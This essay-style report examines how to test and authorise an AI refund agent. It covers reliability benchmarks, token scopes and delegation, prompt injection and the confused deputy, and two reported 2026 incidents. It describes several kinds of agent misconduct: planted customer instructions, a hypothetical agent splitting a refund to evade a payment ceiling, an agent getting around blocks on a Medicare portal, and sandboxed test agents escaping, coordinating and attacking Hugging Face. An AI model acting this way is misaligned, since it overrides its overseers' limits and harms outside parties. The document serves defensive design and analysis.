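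The 43% for eight correct results is accurate only if every claim is equally likely to go wrong. An agent could also average 90% by always handling nine kinds of claim correctly and always mishandling the tenth. It would then get eight correct results in a row on 90% of the kinds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of the tasks. It did so on 241 tasks, or 47.5%, and failed all 20 runs on another 106.

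If an agent always fails on a certain kind of claim, a test that includes that kind will probably expose the failure, and the shop can send those claims to staff. The remaining 160 tasks are more troublesome because the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on them, so one successful test is weak evidence about the next attempt.

All three calculations also assume that future claims will resemble the tested ones. As Rabanser and colleagues explain, engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what demands the system will face and how often. Agents have no fixed set of demands. The demands on the refund desk will change when the shop starts selling electric bicycles, when customers begin to write complaints with their own AI tools, or when someone rewrites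 the policy pages. The old failure rate may then no longer apply, even if the agent has not changed. A new fault code also changes what Version A does, but the manager can work out the effect by reading the rule.

Model updates cause a similar problem, since the 1,000 clean tests were run on the old model and, strictly speaking, the count returns to zero. Retesting also takes more than comparing one run of the same test on each version, because an improvement of three percentage points may be noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of a programming test with each of six combinations of model and surrounding software. Scores for the same combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and they still varied at temperature zero.

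Some of the variation between runs may not come from the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays in the test environment among the causes. A tester who sees a failure should find out whether the agent misjudged the claim or the order database failed to respond.

### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first set, τ-bench, has tasks very similar to the refund desk's. It simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The second set, GAIA, contains 165 general tasks that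 may involve searching the web or handling files.

The researchers planned five runs of each task, with the temperature at zero where they could set it. They also reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the tools and changed the format of the data. A language model then checked the agents' records for rule violations, such as incorrect charges or missing identity checks.

For each task, they calculated outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of runs that succeeded, and then averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five has a p of 0.6 and scores only 0.04.

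Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was much more accurate than the older GPT-5.2 but only slightly more consistent. The proportion of successful runs rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while the score for outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829. With 26 tasks, those consistency scores mean that GPT-5.2 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on at least six tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on at least five.

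Rabanser and colleagues found the same general pattern across two years of models, with overall reliability improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, and the figures for GPT-5.5 fit this. Princeton reports that its combined consistency score, which also accounts for the steps and resources it used, was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. A refund desk with a few tools and a written policy is closer to the airline tasks than to GAIA.

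Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for all the models, which is a concern for a refund desk. The newest models broke fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 followed the rules in 93.6% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 94.9%, a difference too small to mean much with so few tasks. A large gain in accuracy therefore need not bring a gain in compliance, so the manager has to measure the two separately.

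The study is limited because it covers only two sets of tasks, uses one arrangement of surrounding software for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that a temperature of zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The preprint reported lower scores because its formula, since corrected, gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores still support the conclusion about slow progress.

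Other studies from 2026 include newer models. *OpenGameEval* tests agents on programming in a game engine, and *DMAIC-Bench* tests them on multi-stage data analysis. The table shows how often a model succeeded on a task at least once and how often it succeeded every time. The figures for *DMAIC-Bench* cover one group of 48 tasks. The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and succeeding every time is harder over more attempts.

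| Study | Model | Runs in a series | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| *OpenGameEval* | Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 80.4% | 48.8% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 39.6% | 31.2% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 37.5% | 33.3% |

Individual cases can vary more than these totals suggest. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

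The gap between occasional and consistent success can also be small. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports five runs of 467 tasks that required agents to make long series of dependent requests to other software. The strongest models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when a task had to succeed in all five runs than they did in the average run. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, scored 26.3 points lower. For some structured work, then, choosing a good model removes most of the inconsistency, though the model may still make mistakes.

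A refund desk sends the money on the model's first attempt, so the shop should prefer a model that succeeds consistently, which may not be the one that solves the most problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares agents on difficult programming tasks, with five runs of each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Succeeding at least once can be enough for a programmer, who can ask for several attempts and keep the one that works.

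*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares repeated runs of identical requests, with a score of 1 for perfect agreement. Agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same details. The variation in details was not significantly related to failure, so much of it was probably harmless, such as different wording in a search. On the refund desk, however, the payment amount is one of those details, so a tester should check the exact amounts as well as whether the agent used the right tool.

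### The comparison with human staff

A manager might reply that shops approve clerks in much the same way. Nobody writes down what a clerk will do with every possible complaint. The manager trains the clerk, checks some of the first refunds, and accepts occasional mistakes. If this is responsible with a person, relying on an error rate seems responsible with an agent too.

The reply is right about approval in general. An organisation that insisted on settling every outcome in advance could not use clerks or agents, and would have to refuse or refer every claim its written rules did not cover. In some respects, an agent is easier to test than a clerk. The shop can put 1,000 invented claims through it before customers use it, or change only the customer's name on a claim to see whether the result changes.

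The comparison is weaker when it comes to how mistakes spread. If one of five clerks misunderstands the £100 limit, about a fifth of the claims are at risk, and a colleague may notice. The same error in Version B can affect every claim if it handles them all. Running five copies of the agent would not help, because they share a model and its weaknesses. The clerks and the agent can therefore have the same average error rate but expose the shop to very different losses.

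A manager also has more than test results to go on when judging a clerk. A clerk who has correctly refused several refunds over £100 probably understands the limit and will apply it to a complaint with different wording. The results for reworded instructions show that this needs to be tested with an agent. The clerk is also the same person each day, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind Version B between one day's claims and the next.

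Good clerks ask for help with the claims they are likely to get wrong, which makes their error rate easier to tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for a similar ability by asking them to rate their confidence after each task. They calculated how often a successful task received a higher rating than a failed one. Random ratings would give about 50%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 72%. Even with GPT-5.5, a shop that sent only low-confidence claims to staff would still miss many of the failures.

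Finally, a clerk can tell the owner why they gave a particular £150 refund. With Version B, the manager has to answer instead, and can't use an acceptable failure rate to explain why this customer received the money. The manager can still say which claims the shop tested, what failure rate it accepted and why, and whether anyone repeated the tests after the last update.

None of this shows that clerks make fewer mistakes than the agent. The shop can test that by giving its staff and the agent the same past claims and having someone mark the results without knowing who produced them. It should compare both the total number of mistakes and the largest loss that a single misunderstanding could cause before someone stopped it.

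## Granting permission before the system has chosen its actions

Testing lets the manager estimate how often Version B will make mistakes. How much each mistake can cost depends on what the agent can do, and the shop has to decide that before the first claim arrives.

### How an agent gets the power to pay

A language model can write a request for £150, but the money moves only if a payment service accepts the request. The service has to identify the sender, so the shop gives the agent an identity, usually its own account. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. If Version B used the manager's login, which would be less trouble to set up, the payment records would show the manager's name beside every refund.

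The agent also needs credentials. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, the manager consents once and a server issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to its requests. The token has an expiry time and a list of scopes, such as "read orders" and "create refunds". The payment service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, and that its scopes cover the request. The shop can add a spending limit, which for Version B is £200 per payment.

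A written instruction such as "Follow the refund policy" is only text in the model's context. Unless the shop builds a separate check, no software compares the payment with the instruction before the money is sent.

The manager has to grant all this before knowing which steps the agent will take. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's own system or send them to an outside service, but permission to read a record does not include permission to send it to another company. The assistant may not know which route it needs until it sees some results. Similarly, Version B might need a repair firm's opinion on a coffee machine, and the manager has to decide in advance whether it may ask for one.

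Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The manager can work these out for Version A by reading the code, but has to guess for Version B, and a cautious guess will block some useful work. South describes setting the scope of flexible agents in advance as "at odds with least privilege".

### Four sets of actions

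Permission, instruction and purpose each mark out a set of the agent's actions. A fourth set contains everything that is technically possible with the agent's tools and credentials, including through faults in the surrounding software. The shop permits Version B to pay up to £200 but instructs it to follow the policy, with its £100 limit. Authorised actions are those in the overlap of permission, instruction and purpose:

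authorised = permitted ∩ instructed ∩ within the purpose,

where ∩ means the overlap between sets. The table applies this to four refunds, all of which were possible because the agent paid them.

| Refund | Permitted | Instructed | Within the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 for a faulty lamp after 10 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| £90 to an evident fraudster | Yes | Yes | No |
| £150 for a coffee machine | Yes | No | No |
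| £250 for a television | No | No | No |

The payment tool's £200 ceiling should have made the £250 refund impossible. Perhaps one server was running an old copy of the tool without the ceiling, much as Knight Capital had an old program on one of its servers. Enforcement of the ceiling failed, and an investigator can look for the fault.

When the agent paid £150, the payment tool worked as the shop had set it up. But the shop had set the tool's ceiling higher than its policy allowed and relied on the agent to follow the written limit.

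In the £90 refund example, suppose the agent has been instructed to accept a photograph as evidence of a fault. A customer sends a photograph of a broken lamp, and the same photograph has already appeared in eight other claims, each under a different name but with the same bank account. The claim meets every condition written in the instructions, but no manager would want to pay it.

Version A mostly avoids the first two problems because its £100 condition is both the instruction and the control. If the approved release is running, the desk cannot pay £150 or £250. Its code doesn't settle the question of purpose, though, because it would also pay the fraudster if the form contained an approved fault code. The manager could discover this by noticing that no condition concerns earlier claims, then add one that catches every repeated bank account. Version B might do better without a new rule,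 because the model may recognise the repeated photograph as suspicious, but the manager can't be sure that it will do so each time.

Version B's token and ceiling determine only what the agent is permitted to do. The obvious improvement is to lower the ceiling to £100. The payment tool could also read the purchase date from the order record, refuse claims after 30 days, and allow only one refund per purchase. Without that last rule, the agent could refund the coffee machine in two payments of £75. A daily limit on total refunds is also sensible, since 500 mistaken refunds of £100 would cost £50,000 without any single payment exceeding the ceiling.

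Each of these changes turns an instruction into a permission. The shop gives up little by making them, because claims outside the policy have to go to staff anyway. The agent would still have to interpret the customer's description to judge whether the goods are faulty. Replacing that judgement with a fixed rule would remove the shop's main reason for choosing Version B.

### Five ways a grant can fail

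The Decentralized Identity Foundation develops standards for digital identity. Its editor's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes five ways delegated authority can fail even when the underlying systems work as designed.

Someone may grant more authority than the task needs or never set an end date. Bucci and colleagues argue that a grant should end when its justification does, and that expiry dates help in practice because they limit how long a forgotten grant can do harm. Grants that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may read customers' addresses and send emails can email those addresses to a stranger, although nobody meant to allow that.

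Attestation fails when nobody can verify the link between what a person authorised and what the agent did. Bucci and colleagues mention a system in which the permission and the request had separate signatures, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The solution was a single signature covering both.

A rule does not properly enforce authority unless software applies it at the moment of action, and no software applies the £100 limit on Version B's policy page. Enforcement can also fail when the payment service cannot reach the server that holds the latest permissions and pays anyway. Bucci and colleagues say that most systems carry on in that situation, and recommend refusing by default, with exceptions only where the designer has justified them, as for emergency access.

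Authentication fails most obviously when someone steals the agent's token. Even a successful identity check doesn't establish whether the agent should still be acting. An attacker without the token can also plant instructions in text the agent reads, causing the genuine agent to make the attacker's request.

Finally, the agent may misinterpret its authority. Bucci and colleagues compare this to sending someone out for milk and getting the wrong kind. A person who is unsure will often ask, but an agent carries on unless someone has designed a way for it to stop and refer the matter to a human.

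The categories overlap, and Bucci and colleagues discuss planted instructions under both enforcement and authentication, but the categories still help to distinguish the refunds in the table. The £250 payment was a failure of enforcement. The £150 payment happened because the shop neither bounded the agent's authority at £100 nor enforced that limit in the tool. The £90 payment was a failure of interpretation. Poor attestation caused none of these payments, but it could prevent the owner from telling them apart afterwards.

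Engineers have established remedies for much of this, including narrower scopes, signatures and checks at the point of payment. Interpretation is harder, partly because credentials don't contain the information a check would need. As Bucci and colleagues point out, current standards can record that a person consented but not why.

### When a valid grant no longer fits

A permission that was right when the shop issued it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

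Suppose that at 9.00 Version B receives an eight-hour token containing the £200 limit. At 10.00 the manager learns that a gang is submitting false claims and lowers the limit to £20. If the payment service checks only the token, the agent can keep making payments of up to £200 until 17.00. At one payment a minute, that is 420 payments, totalling up to £84,000. If tokens lasted five minutes and their replacements contained the new limit, the agent could make about five more payments under the old limit, worth at most £1,000.

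Short-lived tokens don't help if software renews them without checking whether the task is still appropriate. A shop might let its agent refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle, then forget to withdraw the permission when the recall ends. Bucci and colleagues call the use of valid credentials after their purpose has ended "ghost execution". They want systems to check authority at the time of each action. Even then, a payment and a cancellation can be sent at about the same time, and the service has to process one of them first.

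Version A could have the same problem if it approved claims in the evening and paid them overnight. But its programmer would know about the delay and could add a second check before payment. An agent's run can include unplanned delays, such as waiting for a customer to reply. Zhou and Zhang also warn about retries. If the payment service fails to confirm a refund, the agent may try again and pay twice.

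The person who granted permission can also become unreachable or impaired. Bucci and colleagues propose that software should track whether this person is reachable and capable, using five states that range from normal to permanently incapacitated. If the person became impaired, an agent could continue with actions they had approved in advance, but would not treat their new instructions as authoritative. A shop can use a simpler arrangement, such as transferring the manager's authority to a colleague when the manager is ill or leaves. The proposal matters more for a personal agent whose user develops dementia. The software would then have to infer impairment from the user's behaviour, and Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to make that judgement.

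### Passing authority to another agent

Version B might give part of a claim to a second agent, which might in turn use a third. Authority should never grow along this chain. If A₀ is the set of actions that the manager permits the first agent to take, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets that the agents then pass on, the shop wants

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂,

where ⊇ means that each set contains all of the next one. An agent may pass on everything it has received, but it should normally pass on only what the smaller task requires.

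Some credentials enforce this mathematically. With a kind of token called a macaroon, the payment service starts with a secret key K and a function H that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. It gives the first agent s₀ = H(K, token number). Before passing the token on, the agent adds two restrictions:

s₁ = H(s₀, "no more than £90")

s₂ = H(s₁, "order 4417 only")

The second agent receives the token number, the list of restrictions and s₂. The payment service has K, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that s₂ matches the list. The second agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove one, because it would need s₀ or s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂.

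Engineers have known about macaroons since 2014, but South still found in 2025 that chains of agents lacked clear mechanisms for narrowing authority. Zhou and Zhang describe newer research systems that do narrow it, but the common protocols for connecting agents standardise only broad scopes. Bucci and colleagues consider it a mistake, too, for a shop to forbid its agent to delegate at all, because an agent that cannot issue a narrower credential may share its own, which carries its full authority.

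A narrower credential can also convey the limits on an action without the reason for it. Suppose the first agent notices the repeated photograph and asks a second agent to investigate order 4417, with permission to refund up to £90 if the claim proves genuine. If the message doesn't mention the suspicion, the second agent may see an ordinary broken lamp and issue a refund that complies with every restriction in the token.

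### Deciding when the action is known

Three proposals from 2026 postpone part of the decision until the agent has produced a specific request.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out rules under which an agent gains the power to carry out only one exact action at a time. For a refund, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Someone with authority creates a structured record of intent, such as "refund order 4417 to the original card, up to £100, today only".
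2. The agent proposes one complete action, such as paying £80 to that card for that order.
3. A fixed program compares the proposal with the record of intent and with two sets of rules. The shop's day-to-day rules can add restrictions to its basic rules but cannot weaken them. The program also refuses if any required evidence is missing, out of date, contradictory or uncertain.
4. If the proposal passes, the program issues a grant that works once, for that action only.
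5. When the agent presents the grant, the payment service checks it again, makes the payment and marks the grant as used, all in one indivisible step.

If the amount changes by even £1, the agent needs a new decision. The final check also closes most of the gap between check and use.

Wu and colleagues tested a small reference program for financial transfers. It gave the expected results on 34 fixed cases and on 15 checks of how grants expire, change or become invalid. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it received a request to revoke a grant and a request to use it at the same time, and no transfer followed a revocation. These results are encouraging but limited, because the program kept its records in memory and was not part of a real payment service. Keeping the payment and the grant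 consistent would be harder with an outside bank.

The program cannot check whether the record of intent is right. If someone has entered the wrong recipient, it will ensure that the money goes to that person. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the method gives no protection if the agent can reach the money another way, such as with an administrator's password.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, begin with a problem very like the shop's. An agent may have permission to issue refunds up to some limit, but its access rights don't determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval. They define a successful attack as one that produces an action *a* for which

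access is valid, and *a* ∉ O,

where O is the set of actions that the agent's owner intends. Their framework, AgentBound, therefore adds two sources of rules to ordinary access rights. One is a "constitution", in which the owner writes and signs rules about the agent's behaviour. The other is a description of what an action does on the system where it takes effect, including whether anyone can reverse it.

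Each source produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. For the £90 refund, the access rights would permit the payment, but a rule about repeated photographs could require a review. A person could then approve the refund. But if the access rights had denied it, no approval under the constitution could override that denial. For agents that run at regular intervals, AgentBound issues a new short-lived credential for each run and ties it to the latest version of the constitution.

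Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported any results. They define failure by what the owner intends, but the software can check only what the owner has written in the constitution, a weakness that testing might not reveal. Some of the suggested rules also depend on the agent's confidence, which is an unreliable basis for deciding on a payment, as the airline tests showed.

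Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes making an agent's authority depend on the current evidence about it. A person sets a ceiling that the agent can never raise. Below it, the software calculates how much authority the evidence supports, using a policy people also set. The method distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. If the supplier replaces the model, Version B's 1,000 clean tests remain valid but no longer apply, because they tested the old model. The shop could automatically cut the limit to £20 until someone repeats the tests.

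Each change in authority increases a version number. A request carries the version number in force when the software approved it, and a gateway rejects the request if that number is out of date. This would stop a £150 refund that the software had approved before the limit fell to £20.

Shajari built a prototype for an AI trading system with a simulated broker. When the market moved into conditions that the earlier evaluation hadn't covered, the prototype cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew permission for live trading. It restored both when the market returned to normal. Under a second, less cautious policy, the prototype responded to the same evidence by setting the limit at $5,000 and letting live trading continue. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The gateway also stopped an order with an old version number from reaching the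 broker.

These controlled tests of software rules don't show that the limits would prevent losses. Shajari did not test gradual expansion from a low starting limit, delegation between agents, or restrictions based on an agent's behaviour. The prototype responds only to changes it has been configured to monitor. If the supplier replaced Version B's model without notice, the shop's limit would stay the same.

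The evidence in the experiment did not determine whether $1,000 or $5,000 was the right limit, so people would still have to choose between the two policies and justify their choice.

### Purpose and the cost of narrow permission

All three proposals could stop the £150 refund if the shop entered the £100 limit correctly and left no other way to pay out the money, but none would reliably stop the £90 refund. Each needs a written substitute for the manager's purpose, whether that is a record of intent, a constitution or a policy.

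The manager can improve the substitute after an incident by adding a rule. A rule against repeated photographs makes paying out on one a breach of instructions, and a tool that compares photographs can enforce the rule. But the next fraudster may send a new photograph each time. Zhou and Zhang note that people often cannot fully describe the behaviour they want until they have seen a system at work. Any grant of permission will therefore leave out part of the purpose, although a manager who has already seen a trick has little excuse for not adding a rule against it.

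The other response is to permit less. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a month that the policy allows, and 600 of them are for £50 or less. Lowering the ceiling from £100 to £50 halves the largest payment the agent can make by mistake, but it sends the other 400 claims to staff, who need 40 hours to review them at six minutes each. If the agent would have paid only two fraudulent claims among the 400, the shop probably spends more on staff time than it saves.

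The checks can be fast. Shajari measured about 3.6 millionths of a second to recalculate an agent's authority, not counting time spent on the model, the network or any database. The bigger drawback is that the controls refuse some good actions or refer them to staff, and neither Shajari nor Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this in a working business.

Restricting what the agent can read can even make a bad payment more likely. If the shop lets Version B read only the order in the current claim, the agent cannot see that the photograph has appeared eight times before. It needs access to other customers' claims to detect the fraud. Zhou and Zhang argue that a grant of permission should allow useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow. For the refund desk, this suggests broad permission to read but narrow permission to pay. The shop would then have to protect more personal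 data, and the agent would read more text written by strangers, some of which may contain planted instructions.

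## How executed actions depart from what was authorised

Version B, the refund agent, has to read whatever customers send, which can include instructions as well as complaints. If the agent follows those instructions, it uses the shop's permissions on the customer's behalf. Agents have also exceeded their authority when nobody was trying to manipulate them, and several serious cases became public in 2026.

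### The confused deputy

Programs misused their permissions on behalf of users long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

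The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had one authority from Tymshare, for the statistics, and another from the customer, for the debugging output, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a particular request.

Hardy asks who is to blame and finds no easy answer. The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the new permission. Extra checks would not have helped much, because the compiler could not contain a list of every sensitive file, and some customers might have had a good reason to write to that directory.

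Hardy's solution was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name. No customer would have a capability for the billing file, so none could pass one to the compiler. A payment token restricted to order 4417 protects a refund desk similarly, because the token does not authorise payment on any other order.

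### Why a language model is harder to protect

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction and follows it. Programmers often compare it to SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the query language SQL. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that this comparison could lead programmers to expect a cure that doesn't exist.

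In an SQL injection, an attacker enters part of a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, such as the one for a surname. If the website's software pastes the entry into its own command, the database runs both. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which gives the database the command q and the customer's entry v separately:

result = run(q, v)

The database never interprets v as part of the command, whatever it contains.

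A language model has no separate input for v. The surrounding software joins the instructions, the retrieved data and the history into one sequence, and any token in it can affect the model's output, whoever wrote it. On the refund desk, a customer could add a line to a complaint saying that the manager has already approved a £200 refund, and the agent might pay it.

Developers try to create the missing boundary by marking outside text as data, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, or detecting suspicious text. David C accepts that some of these methods make attacks harder, but is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be completely solved.

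He therefore advises organisations to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit that damage with deterministic software. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do that job without a language model. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, the rule would stop Version B from paying refunds, because customers can only request them. The shop could still let the model assess the complaint and have a fixed program decide whether to pay.

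### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Some designs aim to stop planted text from changing an agent's course of action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) is a guide to one such design, plan-then-execute, in which the agent writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data. Software can check the plan against the organisation's rules before the agent carries it out, and the plan cannot change afterwards.

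*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a setup in which a trusted planner lists the tool calls and outputs that the user's request requires. The model then carries out the plan, and a monitor allows or refuses each call. The paper judges whether the agent is secure by comparing it with a hypothetical agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. This separates the damage an injection causes from damage the plan would have allowed anyway.

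An instruction planted in outside data cannot add a payment to a fixed plan, but if the plan already includes a payment, the instruction may be able to change the amount. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* calls the design "no panacea" and recommends combining it with other controls. *PlanGuard* (2026) adds a second model to check an agent's tool calls. PlanGuard's planner never sees the outside data, so an attacker cannot use that data to influence it. The checking model reads the details of each call, which could contain a planted instruction, but the tool would often reject an instruction placed in a field meant for a date or a currency.

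Both additions make the system slower and more expensive, because it has to run a language model two more times. Results for a design called CaMeL give an idea of how many fewer tasks an agent completes when it is protected. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which David C also cites, and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions in some of the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantees come from ordinary software that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the shop's or user's rules before a tool call, so they are only as good as those rules.

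On a refund desk, the loss of flexibility could be greater. The customer's complaint is untrusted, so the planner would have to work without reading it and would produce much the same plan for every claim: retrieve the order, identify the fault, check the limits, and pay or refer the claim to staff. If a customer mentioned that the manufacturer had recalled the lamp, the agent could not add a search for the recall notice. The desk would partly return to a fixed sequence, with the model used only to match complaints to fault codes.

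That may be the best design for this shop. A customer could still plant text that makes the model choose the wrong fault code, but a dishonest customer could enter the same false code on Version A's form. If fixed software takes the amount and the date from the order record, planting text gains the customer no more than lying on the form would. The manager can also read the plan before approving it, which is impossible when the agent decides each step as it goes.

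### A Medicare portal in Australia

Overreach occurs when an agent pursuing its assigned task goes beyond what was authorised, with no attacker involved. Suppose the shop has lowered the payment tool's ceiling to £100, and the manager tells Version B to clear every open claim by Friday. The tool blocks a £150 refund for the coffee machine, so the agent makes two payments of £75. This completes the task but defeats the limit, and the agent read no instruction to split the refund.

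In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what the agent did from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

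The agent was entitled to use the portal's public statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal had refused requests and that the agent "found a way around those blocks". According to OpenAI's email to the government, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

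OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but the agent would have lacked authority even if an OpenAI manager had approved the break-in. A company can authorise an agent to do only what the company itself has the right to do, and only the Australian government could allow anyone to read those files.

OpenAI was slow to inform the Australian government of the breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health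 portal* (2026). He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for AI legislation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A larger incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The agents could install software packages through an internal service.

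Instead, agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. One unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a research non-profit, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board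 for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting the intended flaws. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to expect the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

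The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope. One agent paused after writing that the task was to exploit the assigned target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. The second agent had no right to authorise the attack. The first had mistaken a message in its context for an order from someone in charge, much as in a prompt injection, although there was no outside attacker. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

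OpenAI said the incident "should never have occurred". It quarantined the main model, delayed some training and tightened its requirements for isolation and monitoring. It also disclosed that an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. In Bovens's terms this is a problem of many hands, because the group that had the warning was not the one with the power to act on it.

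The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI defined the period it would cover, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI responded. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some judgements about editing and redaction.

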